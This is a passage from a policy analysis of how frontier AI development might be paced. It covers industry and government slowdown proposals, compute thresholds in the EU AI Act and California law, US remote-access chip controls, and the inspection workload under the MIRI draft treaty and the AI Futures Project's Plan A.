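2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. If one of them refuses, it can overtake the rest.
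3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. If China stays out, the other countries can slow down only for as long as their lead lasts.

Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time for safety research. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Two months later, Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knew what pacing meant or how it would work.

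The second step may also be illegal without government support, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. This suspicion is reasonable, since companies that can monitor and punish each other well enough to sustain a slowdown could also sustain high prices. A government can avoid much of this problem by setting the limits itself.

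Amodei outlined such a law in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require companies to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days but that Anthropic has adopted only 14, and attributes the difference to competitive pressure. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

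Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait far too short. Häggström assumes six more generations of Claude once AI starts rapidly improving itself. A 14-day wait for each generation would add at most 12 weeks in total. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months, and probably less, because researchers could continue with older models in the meantime.

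The longer waits would be hard for one company to adopt alone. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Amodei as saying that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. A company could therefore lose its lead over an American rival after one or two waits. The law would solve that problem within the United States because it would apply to every company at or near the frontier. But if Chinese developers didn't wait, six rounds could use up the whole American lead. Congress also may not pass such a law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic.

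### A common limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki's example of a milestone that developers would have to reach before crossing a common limit is a successor to today's monitoring of chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test. A developer at 0.76 would reach that range in five or six months at the recent pace that Cotra and Denain measured, or in about three years at OpenAI's earlier pace.

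All developers able to reach the limit would have to join the agreement, and their number would grow while the leaders waited. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, chip performance per dollar keeps growing 1.4-fold a year, and followers get both gains at once, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute would reach the limit about 13 months after them, and one with a hundredth about 26 months after. Copying could shorten these delays. An agreement that begins with three companies might therefore need many more members within two years. If a newcomer refuses to stop, the others have to let it exceed the limit or abandon the limit themselves.

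The companies would also need a common way to measure loss. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.75. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, but the companies would also need to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data.

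Kaplan replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Because loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, a company could stop at the agreed loss and use reinforcement learning to keep improving its models. Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements alongside loss, and an agreement would need them.

### Slowing American developers by law

More than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on pacing. In response, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested four ways in which the government could start with American companies. The AI Futures Project is a research group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. Its options are:

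- a temporary pause, for example by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers;
- minimum shares of compute for customers (perhaps 70%) and for published safety research (perhaps 25%), which would leave little for improving models;
- a ban on using models for AI research until perhaps nine months after their training ends;
- a maximum level of risk for each company, judged by outside assessors.

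A domestic slowdown would bind American companies but not Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project thinks it would still be worthwhile. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because Chinese developers rely partly on American models and algorithms. The US government could let its companies speed up again if China came close. A domestic slowdown could therefore provide about a year of extra time, while an international agreement could provide years or even decades.

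If a government limits the risk each company may take, the total risk grows with the number of companies. In one example, three companies may each run a 1% risk per month of AI permanently taking control from humans. If the risks are independent, their combined risk over 17 months is about 40%. With six companies it would be 64%, and with twenty, 97%. The government would therefore need to set a limit for the whole group and reduce each company's allowance whenever another joined. Independence is a pessimistic assumption for large groups, because companies with similar systems would probably fail in similar ways.

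Companies could also agree among themselves on a maximum level of risk. The AI Futures Project compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting but both do better if they keep cooperating. It calls such an agreement very fragile, because a single defection could send everyone back to racing.

### Does a slowdown protect the leaders?

Allyn (2026) reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that critics of a slowdown say it could strengthen the largest developers just as many others are trying to catch up. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* expresses suspicion of regulatory capture, in which a dominant company shapes the rules to protect itself. Karpf finds it troubling that the call for pacing came from the company that was winning the race and preparing to go public.

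Amodei replies that the rules should apply only to the largest developers. California's SB 53, which makes them publish their safety protocols, exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. In a statement on American AI leadership, Amodei said that Anthropic had supported this exemption and proposed an early version of it. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a startup with billions from investors and no sales could train a frontier model and still qualify for the exemption.

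How much a slowdown protects the leaders depends on what it limits. A fixed limit on capability lets followers catch up but stops anyone from overtaking. Slowing everyone's progress by the same proportion keeps the order the same and makes each follower wait longer. A waiting period for only the most advanced models holds back the leaders and helps their rivals. The objection therefore applies much more to equal slowdowns than to Amodei's waiting period.

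Compliance costs can protect leading developers under any of these rules. In Sutton's simpler model, a market of size 100 supports five firms if the entry cost is 4. If audits and evaluators raise the cost to 9, the market supports only three. An exemption for small companies delays this cost until they have grown.

Some followers may not mind the leaders staying ahead. Siegler (2026) notes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that Microsoft and Amazon have both said they can accept others leading at the frontier, and that they own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. They would share in the leaders' profits from a slowdown, so they have less reason to undermine it than an independent startup would.

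### Companies and states

In late 2026 all three frontier developers are American, so one government could regulate all of them. Extending an agreement to Moonshot would add only one company, but it would also require the Chinese government to take part. One American law could cover even twenty American companies. The government could punish violations, so the agreement would not depend on the companies valuing long-term cooperation over short-term gain.

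No authority stands above states in the same way. By the formula for repeated games, two equal states need a weight of only 0.5, but this assumes that neither can win permanently. A state might think it could, especially if AI brought military superiority.

Several states could matter to an agreement even if only one company remained at the frontier, because a government without a leading developer can subsidise one, steal a model's weights or host data centres for a company that has left a stricter country. States can also outlast companies, so an agreement between states needs to cover countries that might have a frontier developer in ten years. An agreement between companies may need new members after every merger.

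### Keeping the group small or letting others catch up

Anthropic argues that democracies should keep their lead and avoid helping China catch up. Amodei likewise wants talks with China alongside strict controls on chip exports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Countries that are behind have little reason to accept this approach, because they would be cooperating with countries that are trying to keep them behind.

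The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a very different agreement, called Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until 2040. Companies make all their AI research public, which lets dozens of them around the world catch up to the frontier. Plan A is meant to avoid both a secret race and a world in which a few people control the only superintelligent systems.

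For three dozen equal companies, the repeated-game formula requires a weight of 0.97, so Plan A can't depend on the companies' patience. It relies on governments to detect violations and on a threat called mutually assured compute destruction. As Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes it, the United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. Each side's chips would run only while the other kept sending encrypted permission, and each could destroy the other's data centres if it detected cheating.

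Forethought, a research organisation, objects that the deal would make any later race more dangerous. Plan A holds back software improvements from about 2030 but lets computing power grow roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. An explosion that would originally have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Anyone who cheated could also immediately use published algorithms that the deal had banned.

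The number of projects able to set off such an explosion would grow too, as more companies and countries acquired the chips and the software. Each could decide to move first, fearing that another was about to cheat. If the explosion takes days, even very quick detection might come too late.

The threat of destruction may not be credible either. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and race. Forethought calculates that mutual destruction would reduce China's compute from about half of America's to a tenth of it, because each country would be left with the chips it had stored before the deal. In the cartel model, firms punish a cheat by going back to competing, which is in their own interest, but destroying data centres would hurt the country that did it. If there were a third power, such as Europe, the United States might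 have to trust China to destroy European data centres on its behalf.

Forethought is still broadly sympathetic to Plan A, and says a faster explosion would do little added harm if an uncontrolled race would almost certainly end in catastrophe anyway. It leans towards limiting hardware first and letting software improve slowly. This would keep the number of dangerous projects lower, but secret projects could benefit because algorithms leak more easily than chips. The most useful argument for this order is that it is easier to reverse, since governments could allow more data centres later but would struggle to get companies to destroy those already built.

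### Membership and duration under each scenario

An agreement that lasts a few months needs to include only the developers at the frontier. An agreement that holds the leaders at a fixed level for a year also needs to include the developers that could reach that level within the year. The table uses the previous section's ranges for 2030 and the basic formula for equal firms.

| Scenario | Members for a few months | Members for a year | Minimum weight for the year-long group |
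| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling continues | 2 to 4 | 4 to 13 | 0.75 to 0.92 |
| Returns shrink | 3 to 8 | 8 to 15 | 0.88 to 0.93 |
| Money or chips run short | 1 or 2 | 2 to 6 | 0.50 to 0.83 |
| Inference for customers | 3 to 8 | 8 to 15 | 0.88 to 0.93 |
| Secret AI-run research | 1 or 2 | 1 to 5 | 0 to 0.80 |

If scaling continues, an agreement can start small, but under a fixed limit its membership will grow as compute gets cheaper. A waiting period for the newest models would keep the membership smaller because the frontier would still advance. Its main weakness is that each further gain stays valuable, so the leaders always have a reason to cheat.

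Shrinking returns bring in more members but make cheating less profitable. By the formula, if eight companies could each gain a quarter of the usual prize by cheating, they need the same weight, 0.5, as two companies that could each gain all of it. Such an agreement could therefore last longer than its size suggests, but the companies would also gain less from it, because it would limit training they no longer wanted to do.

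A shortage of money or chips leaves fewer companies that need to agree, but a company close to bankruptcy cares little about future profits. It may break the agreement to attract investors, or be bought by a firm that never joined. The agreement would probably last only until funding or chip supplies recovered, when new companies could enter and existing members would have the resources to race again.

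If developers spend more on inference for customers, an agreement that covers only training will miss much of the progress. The agreement would also have to limit how companies run their models. Thousands of organisations can run open-weight models, and they can't all be members, so it would need rules on publishing weights too. It would probably last only until the best published model, given enough inference compute, could do what the members had agreed to delay.

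Secret AI-run research could leave only two companies at the frontier. An agreement between them would be the hardest to keep, because each could hide its progress and might believe that a few months of cheating would put it permanently ahead. They would need outside enforcement from the start. If only one company remained, it would have no rival to make an agreement with, so any limit would have to come from its own government or from a deal between states.

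## What each scenario does to compute thresholds and chip controls

A government that wants to supervise frontier developers has to define them in law, and several have done so by training compute. Governments can also affect the number of frontier developers by restricting who can buy or rent advanced chips. Both approaches rely on a link between computing power and capability, which is stronger in some scenarios than in others.

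### Why laws use training compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they will run, but it can't test what the model can do until later. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives several other reasons for basing thresholds on compute. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the compute figure without learning the developer's secrets. Models that use more compute cost more to train, so a high threshold spares small companies. A developer that uses less compute to avoid the rules will usually end up with a worse model.

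Heim and Koessler recommend compute thresholds only as a first filter. A developer above the threshold should have to notify the regulator and test its model, and the test results should help decide which safeguards it needs.

| Law | Threshold | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with a revenue test for large developers | In force |
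| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Signed in December 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Rescinded |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 FLOP | Never enforced, formally withdrawn in November 2026 |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its compute threshold poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The EU can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. Ord notes that California's SB 53 would not let the state switch to a capability test.

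In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that handles export controls, published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It would have restricted exports of the weights of advanced closed models, but the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the framework.

### Fixed thresholds when scaling continues

Under continued scaling, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. If every tenfold range of compute contains 15 new models, as in Kumar and Manning, and the largest training run follows Epoch AI's median scenario, about 50 new models will be above California's threshold in 2030. Only 15 of them will be within a factor of ten of the largest. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with many more models or raise the threshold.

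If the main danger is a capability that no model has shown before, regulators should concentrate on the 15 largest models and raise the compute threshold as the frontier moves. If it is a known capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, the other 35 models may need supervision too, because a model with that capability stays dangerous after better models appear. Many of those 35 will come from developers that can less easily afford to comply.

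### Fixed thresholds when scaling slows

Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because they let capable models fall below the threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below California's, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is probably below even the EU's, though it scored almost as well as GPT-5. According to IT之家, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 compute threshold alone meant the rules did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

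Continued scaling partly hides this problem, because the leaders' training runs keep growing even as their methods improve. If the largest runs stopped growing at 3×10^26 FLOP while algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, developers could match those models with less than 10^26 FLOP after about seven months, and with less than 10^25 after 23 months. If a chip shortage caused the slowdown, researchers would also have fewer chips for experiments, so algorithms would probably improve more slowly and the thresholds would last longer.

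Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers' models to 10^25 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold each year, this offsets only about 15 months of progress. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because its efficient training leaves more of its models between the current and proposed thresholds.

### Thresholds when capability comes from inference

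In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP matches one trained with 10^27 FLOP by using 10,000 times as much inference compute. The smaller model is below every threshold in the table, even though the model it matches is above all of them.

Ord does not conclude that regulators should abandon thresholds, because extra inference often stops helping after a while and the most capable models will probably still come from large training runs. One remedy Ord considers is a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to use a lot of inference. This would cover DeepSeek-R1, which, according to Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, was trained with about 3.5×10^24 FLOP and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. But leading developers now routinely train their models to reason at length, so the lower threshold would in practice replace the higher one.

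Caparelli Piochi proposes regulating inference directly, through additions to the EU's code of practice. Developers would:

- declare the largest reasoning budget that a customer can set for one call to the model;
- test for dangerous capabilities at that budget;
- keep records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses, and show them to auditors on request.

The code already requires developers to take inference compute into account, so the testing proposal is a modest step. The declared budget is less useful, because an agent can call a model hundreds of times for one task. Five hundred calls of 100,000 tokens each total 50 million tokens, which was enough in AISI's tests to raise the limit on task length from two hours to 14. A declaration also wouldn't restrict somebody who runs an open-weight model on their own chips.

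A compute threshold has to specify whether inference during training counts. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its law. Heim and Koessler advised counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1%. A year later, xAI reportedly trained Grok 4 with about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, so counting only pretraining would have left out about half of the model's training compute.

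The EU's law favours counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, which raises a problem when several models share the same data. Suppose a developer uses 2×10^25 FLOP to generate data, then trains five models on it with 5×10^24 FLOP each. All five exceed the EU's threshold if each model's total includes all the compute used for the data, but none does if the developer divides that compute evenly among them.

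### Other ways to decide whom to cover

| Rule | Developers covered | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 10^25 FLOP, large developers only | Up to 12, on data to mid-2025 | Misses efficient models and small companies |
| At least a tenth of the largest run | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, on the same data | Requires knowing the size of the largest run |
| High company revenue | Established companies | Misses startups with investors but no sales |
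| High company spending on compute | The leaders and other large buyers of chips | Misses developers that catch up cheaply |
| Dangerous capabilities in tests | Any developer whose model has them | Gives an answer only after training |

A threshold relative to the largest training run would keep the number of models covered each year steady at about 15, but few developers publish the figures needed to apply it, and a wrong estimate of the largest run could change which developers are covered. A model would also fall outside the rules whenever a rival trained a much larger one, even though the first model was no safer than before.

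Ord suggests that regulating whole companies may be a better response to secrecy. The EU's rules require oversight only when a developer puts a model on the European market, so a company can keep improving an internal model without oversight. A rule based on total spending would also cover internal models and research agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a company allocates its compute and how much of its AI research is done by AI. Regulators could use these figures to decide which companies need closer supervision. A spending rule best suits the scenario in which AI runs the research, because the developers it covers would need enormous numbers of chips.

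Capability tests would also cover a follower that spent little, but they need a lot of inference compute. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, no model completed the cyber exercise The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. At $2 per million tokens, one attempt of that length costs $60, and ten attempts at each of 100 such tasks cost $60,000. A regulator could afford this for dozens of models but not for every published model, so it would still need a cheap way to choose which ones to test.

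Heim and Koessler also consider a threshold for effective compute, but agreeing on how much to adjust for better algorithms is difficult. The estimates of 3.5-fold and sixfold yearly progress imply gains of about 12-fold and 36-fold over two years, so the same model could be above the threshold by one estimate and well below it by the other.

The EU's combination of a compute threshold and a power to add models based on their capabilities seems the most robust of these approaches. Its biggest gap is models that developers use only internally, which a rule for companies with very high spending could cover.

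### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chip controls can reduce the number of developers directly by keeping some from getting enough computing power. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not subject to its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014.

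A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of this route. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide and also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

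The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined speed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* cites a White House estimate that 26.9 million units equal roughly 1,700 advanced chips, so the new limit equals about 760 chips. At the efficiency of Meta's Llama 3.1 run, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to do 10^26 FLOP, but about 220 days to do the 5.8×10^24 FLOP estimated for Kimi K2.5. The limit therefore rules out the largest training runs but still allows some efficient models to be trained.

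Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count together if they share work over a network as a unified whole. This makes it hard to stay under the limit by splitting a training run among several sites. Data centres that already serve the affected companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. It exempts companies with American headquarters, subject to monthly reports, and the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

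The rule has already disrupted the market. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). But Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimate in *No Red Flags* (2026) that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China despite earlier controls. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, that is around a million H100s, as many as Anthropic had at the end of 2025, though probably spread among many owners.

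### How much a chip shortage slows a developer

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This could reduce how often Moonshot counts as a frontier developer. Suppose every major release starts 64 days behind the leader, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, and the lag then grows by a day each day until the next release. Moonshot would be within 180 days of the leader about 64% of the time with a release every six months, but only 32% with one a year. Smaller updates between major releases would raise both figures.

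The delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 shows how hard it is to separate the effect of chip controls from that of measures against distillation. Z.ai had planned to release the model, which has about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay, and that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027.

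**When training is the bottleneck,** controls hold followers back most if the leaders keep scaling. Suppose algorithms improve sixfold a year for everyone and the leader's training compute grows fourfold, while controls keep a follower's compute flat. The leader's effective compute then grows 24-fold a year and the follower's grows sixfold, so the follower falls about five months further behind each year. If the leader's compute also stops growing, the lag stays constant.

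**When inference is the bottleneck,** controls mainly limit how many customers a developer can serve. Ord expects them to be less effective because a developer can spread inference across many smaller providers. Under the new rule, separate data centres that don't share work can each provide up to the limit. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may train at home and run their models overseas. These developers can also publish their weights and let foreign cloud companies run the models, so they would still count among the organisations that can build near-frontier models.

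**When research is the bottleneck,** the effect depends on how large the experiments have to be. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and another open model. FlashAttention, a faster way to do a central step in the Transformer, took about 6×10^20 FLOP to develop, or 18 days on a single H100. Developers could have made about half of the improvements with only eight H100s. Controls can't stop research on that scale, but they can keep followers from finding methods that help only in large training runs.

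A developer short of chips can also protect its next model by running fewer experiments, and MiniMax and Z.ai have plenty of room to cut back. The shortage would then mainly hurt later models.

### Whether scarcity helps followers

Critics of chip controls argue that scarcity forces developers to become more efficient. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described Chinese developers' work on quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs less memory. Moonshot designed Kimi K2 Thinking to use four-bit numbers, which makes it much cheaper to run. Z.ai says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

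These savings are real but may not close the gap. American developers work on quantisation too, and some research has found that extremely low precision makes models worse. Chinese developers also publish many of their methods, so a leader with ten times as many chips can use the same improvements and keep its tenfold advantage. But published methods make it cheaper for newcomers everywhere to reach a given capability, so controls aimed at China could indirectly increase the number of developers in other countries.

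Controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* finds that the Chinese government supports the semiconductor sector most heavily. If this support succeeds, the United States will lose much of its influence over how many frontier developers China has. For now, Chinese chipmakers still depend on imported equipment and memory. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reports that officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu warned in January that China's AI sector lacked the resources to rival the American leaders. Controls are therefore likely to have their greatest effect over the next few years, especially if the leading developers keep scaling.

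Some of the computing power that Chinese companies give up will go to other customers. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, though falling AI share prices may also have reduced demand. If rents keep falling, the controls will make entry slightly cheaper for developers outside China.

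## What inspectors would have to check in each scenario

Thresholds and chip limits work only if someone can tell whether developers comply. Inspectors need to know where the chips are, who is using them and what they are computing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) concentrates on detecting training runs that an agreement forbids and data centres larger than it allows. A government can look for large data centres on its own, for instance with satellites, but it usually can't learn what the chips inside are doing unless the owner admits inspectors or accepts monitoring devices.

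### Finding the chips and their users

New chips are the easiest to count because they come from few factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN (2025). Chips already in use are harder to find. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, and many have since changed hands or countries.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that tracking only new chips would not be enough, because the danger depends on how many chips go unmonitored, not on their share of the total. That share can shrink quickly, since the stock of chips roughly tripled in 2025. The restricted chips that reached China despite export controls, equal to about a million H100s, were around 5% of all those sold by the end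 of 2025. If the stock tripled twice more, they would be under 1%, but a million H100s in one place could still do 10^26 FLOP in three days.

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They would look for existing chips by combining supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, intelligence gathering, electricity-use data, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers.

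A chip's owner is often not its user. Colossus 1 belongs to xAI, but Anthropic rents all of it, so an inspector who looked only at ownership would credit about 300,000 H100 equivalents to the wrong developer. Inspectors would need rental contracts as well as data center addresses, and would have to update their records whenever a customer moved.

More parties also require more inspections. If every party inspects every other, 3 parties need 6 sets of inspections, 6 need 30, and 20 need 380. A shared agency would need only one set per party, but all of them would have to trust it. The MIRI draft therefore allows the United States and China to verify compliance independently.

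### How far a monitoring line would have to move

Judging by Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B, an H100 does about 4×10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, a thousand H100s would take roughly eight years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors could reasonably ignore a cluster of that size if the capability the agreement was meant to delay took 10^26 FLOP to train. But if better algorithms cut the compute required sixfold each year, it would fall 36-fold in two years, and the same thousand chips would need only about 80 days.

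The table assumes an agreement that monitors every cluster that could reach the capability within a year. It shows the size of the smallest cluster inspectors would have to monitor, and how many clusters of that size there could be if the world had 16 million H100 equivalents in operation and that number stayed fixed.

| Time from now | Smallest cluster to monitor, threefold yearly progress | Smallest cluster to monitor, sixfold yearly progress | Maximum number of such sites, sixfold progress |
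| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 7,900 chips | 7,900 chips | 2,000 |
| One year | 2,600 chips | 1,300 chips | 12,000 |
| Two years | 880 chips | 220 chips | 73,000 |
| Three years | 290 chips | 37 chips | 440,000 |

The real number of sites would be much lower, because most AI chips are in large data centres. Keeping one inspector on duty at each site around the clock takes about five people. If all 16 million chips were in data centres holding 100,000 each, there would be 160 sites, and 800 inspectors would be enough. Two thousand sites would need 10,000 inspectors, and 73,000 sites would need 365,000.

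Governments can respond by requiring owners to move their chips into fewer places or by slowing the algorithmic progress that lowers the threshold. The two most detailed proposals for an international agreement would both concentrate chips in monitored data centres, but they treat algorithms very differently.

### MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit well below the frontier that would have ruled out even DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Anyone with more than 16 H100 equivalents in one place (about $500,000 worth in 2025) has to keep them in a monitored facility.

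Sixteen H100s would take about five years to do 10^24 FLOP, so the chip limit would at first make the training limit hard to break. After two years of the threefold yearly progress in algorithms that Scher and colleagues assume, the same chips could match that run in under seven months. With sixfold yearly progress, they would need only 50 days. To keep the time at five years, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to two at the slower rate, and to less than one at the faster rate. If algorithms kept improving, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

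Scher and colleagues conclude that the treaty also has to ban research that makes general AI models more capable. They are concerned about sudden jumps as well as gradual progress. The Transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the rate they use, and another such jump could come with little warning. Inspectors would interview researchers, rely on whistleblowers, and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

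Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, would instead publish the research and let many companies train models under a shared ceiling on capability. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists its rules for chips:

- Chip factories, the companies that buy AI chips and the data centres that house them all register with the government and accept inspections.
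- Buyers need permission to resell.
- Data centres that train models enter basic facts, such as the size of each run, in a public database, and somebody has to be able to prove that they are running the code they claim to be.
- Eventually, either the United States or China can halt the chips at any time.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large training runs | None above 10^24 FLOP | Legal below a ceiling that rises over time |
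| AI chips | Monitored facilities for more than 16 H100 equivalents | Registration and inspection from factory to data centre |
| Algorithms | Ban on research towards superintelligence | Compulsory publication |
| Consumer devices | Exempt, as long as the research ban holds | Exempt, unless production heads for about twice its current level |
| Frontier developers | No new frontier models | About ten companies with at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035 |

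Data centre inspectors would have a simpler job under the MIRI draft than under Plan A. Any training run well above 10^24 FLOP would be a violation, whatever its purpose. Under Plan A, a legal run and an illegal one could use the same number of chips in the same building, so inspectors would have to look at the code and the model. But the MIRI draft would also require inspectors to judge what thousands of scientists are working on. A secret research project needs far less equipment than a large training run, so this is probably the weakest part of the draft.

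Both plans' chip rules would have some precedent. Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's rules to the American rules for addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. In January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to check their customers' identities and physical security, as part of its plan to sell certain chips to China.

### Whether Anthropic's disclosure shortens an agreement

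Publishing algorithms is safe only if every cluster large enough to use them is monitored. backslashN argues that Anthropic weakened this assumption by disclosing that most of its 2026 Claude models had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Unmonitored clusters might soon be able to train dangerous models, or might be able to already. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, gives two reasons why a pause could not last as long as Plan A expected: frontier models take less compute than people thought, and better algorithms seem easier to find.

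A simple formula shows how much each of these matters:

t = ln(D/U) / ln(g)

D is the compute needed today for the dangerous capability, U is the compute that unmonitored chips in one place can do in a year, and g is the yearly gain from algorithms. The agreement stops working after t years, when the compute required has fallen from D to U. Anthropic's disclosure lowers the best estimate of D, and easier algorithmic progress raises g.

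With the MIRI draft's limit of 16 chips, U is about 2×10^23 FLOP. The table assumes that everyone obeys that limit but that nobody stops algorithms from improving.

| Compute the capability takes today | Threefold yearly progress | Sixfold yearly progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26 FLOP | 5.6 years | 3.5 years |
| 1.5×10^27 FLOP | 8.1 years | 5.0 years |
| 3×10^27 FLOP | 8.7 years | 5.4 years |

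If a frontier model needs only 10^26 FLOP, rather than the 3×10^27 that past growth in the largest runs would suggest, we should expect an agreement to last about two years less at sixfold progress and three years less at threefold. Poor information about chips also shortens the agreement, by about 15 months for each tenfold increase in unmonitored compute at sixfold progress.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the compute required for the more dangerous capabilities is what matters. Nesov guesses that the larger model whose pretraining Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 will take about 1.5×10^27 FLOP. At sixfold progress, the agreement would last five years instead of three and a half if a dangerous capability first appears in a model of that size.

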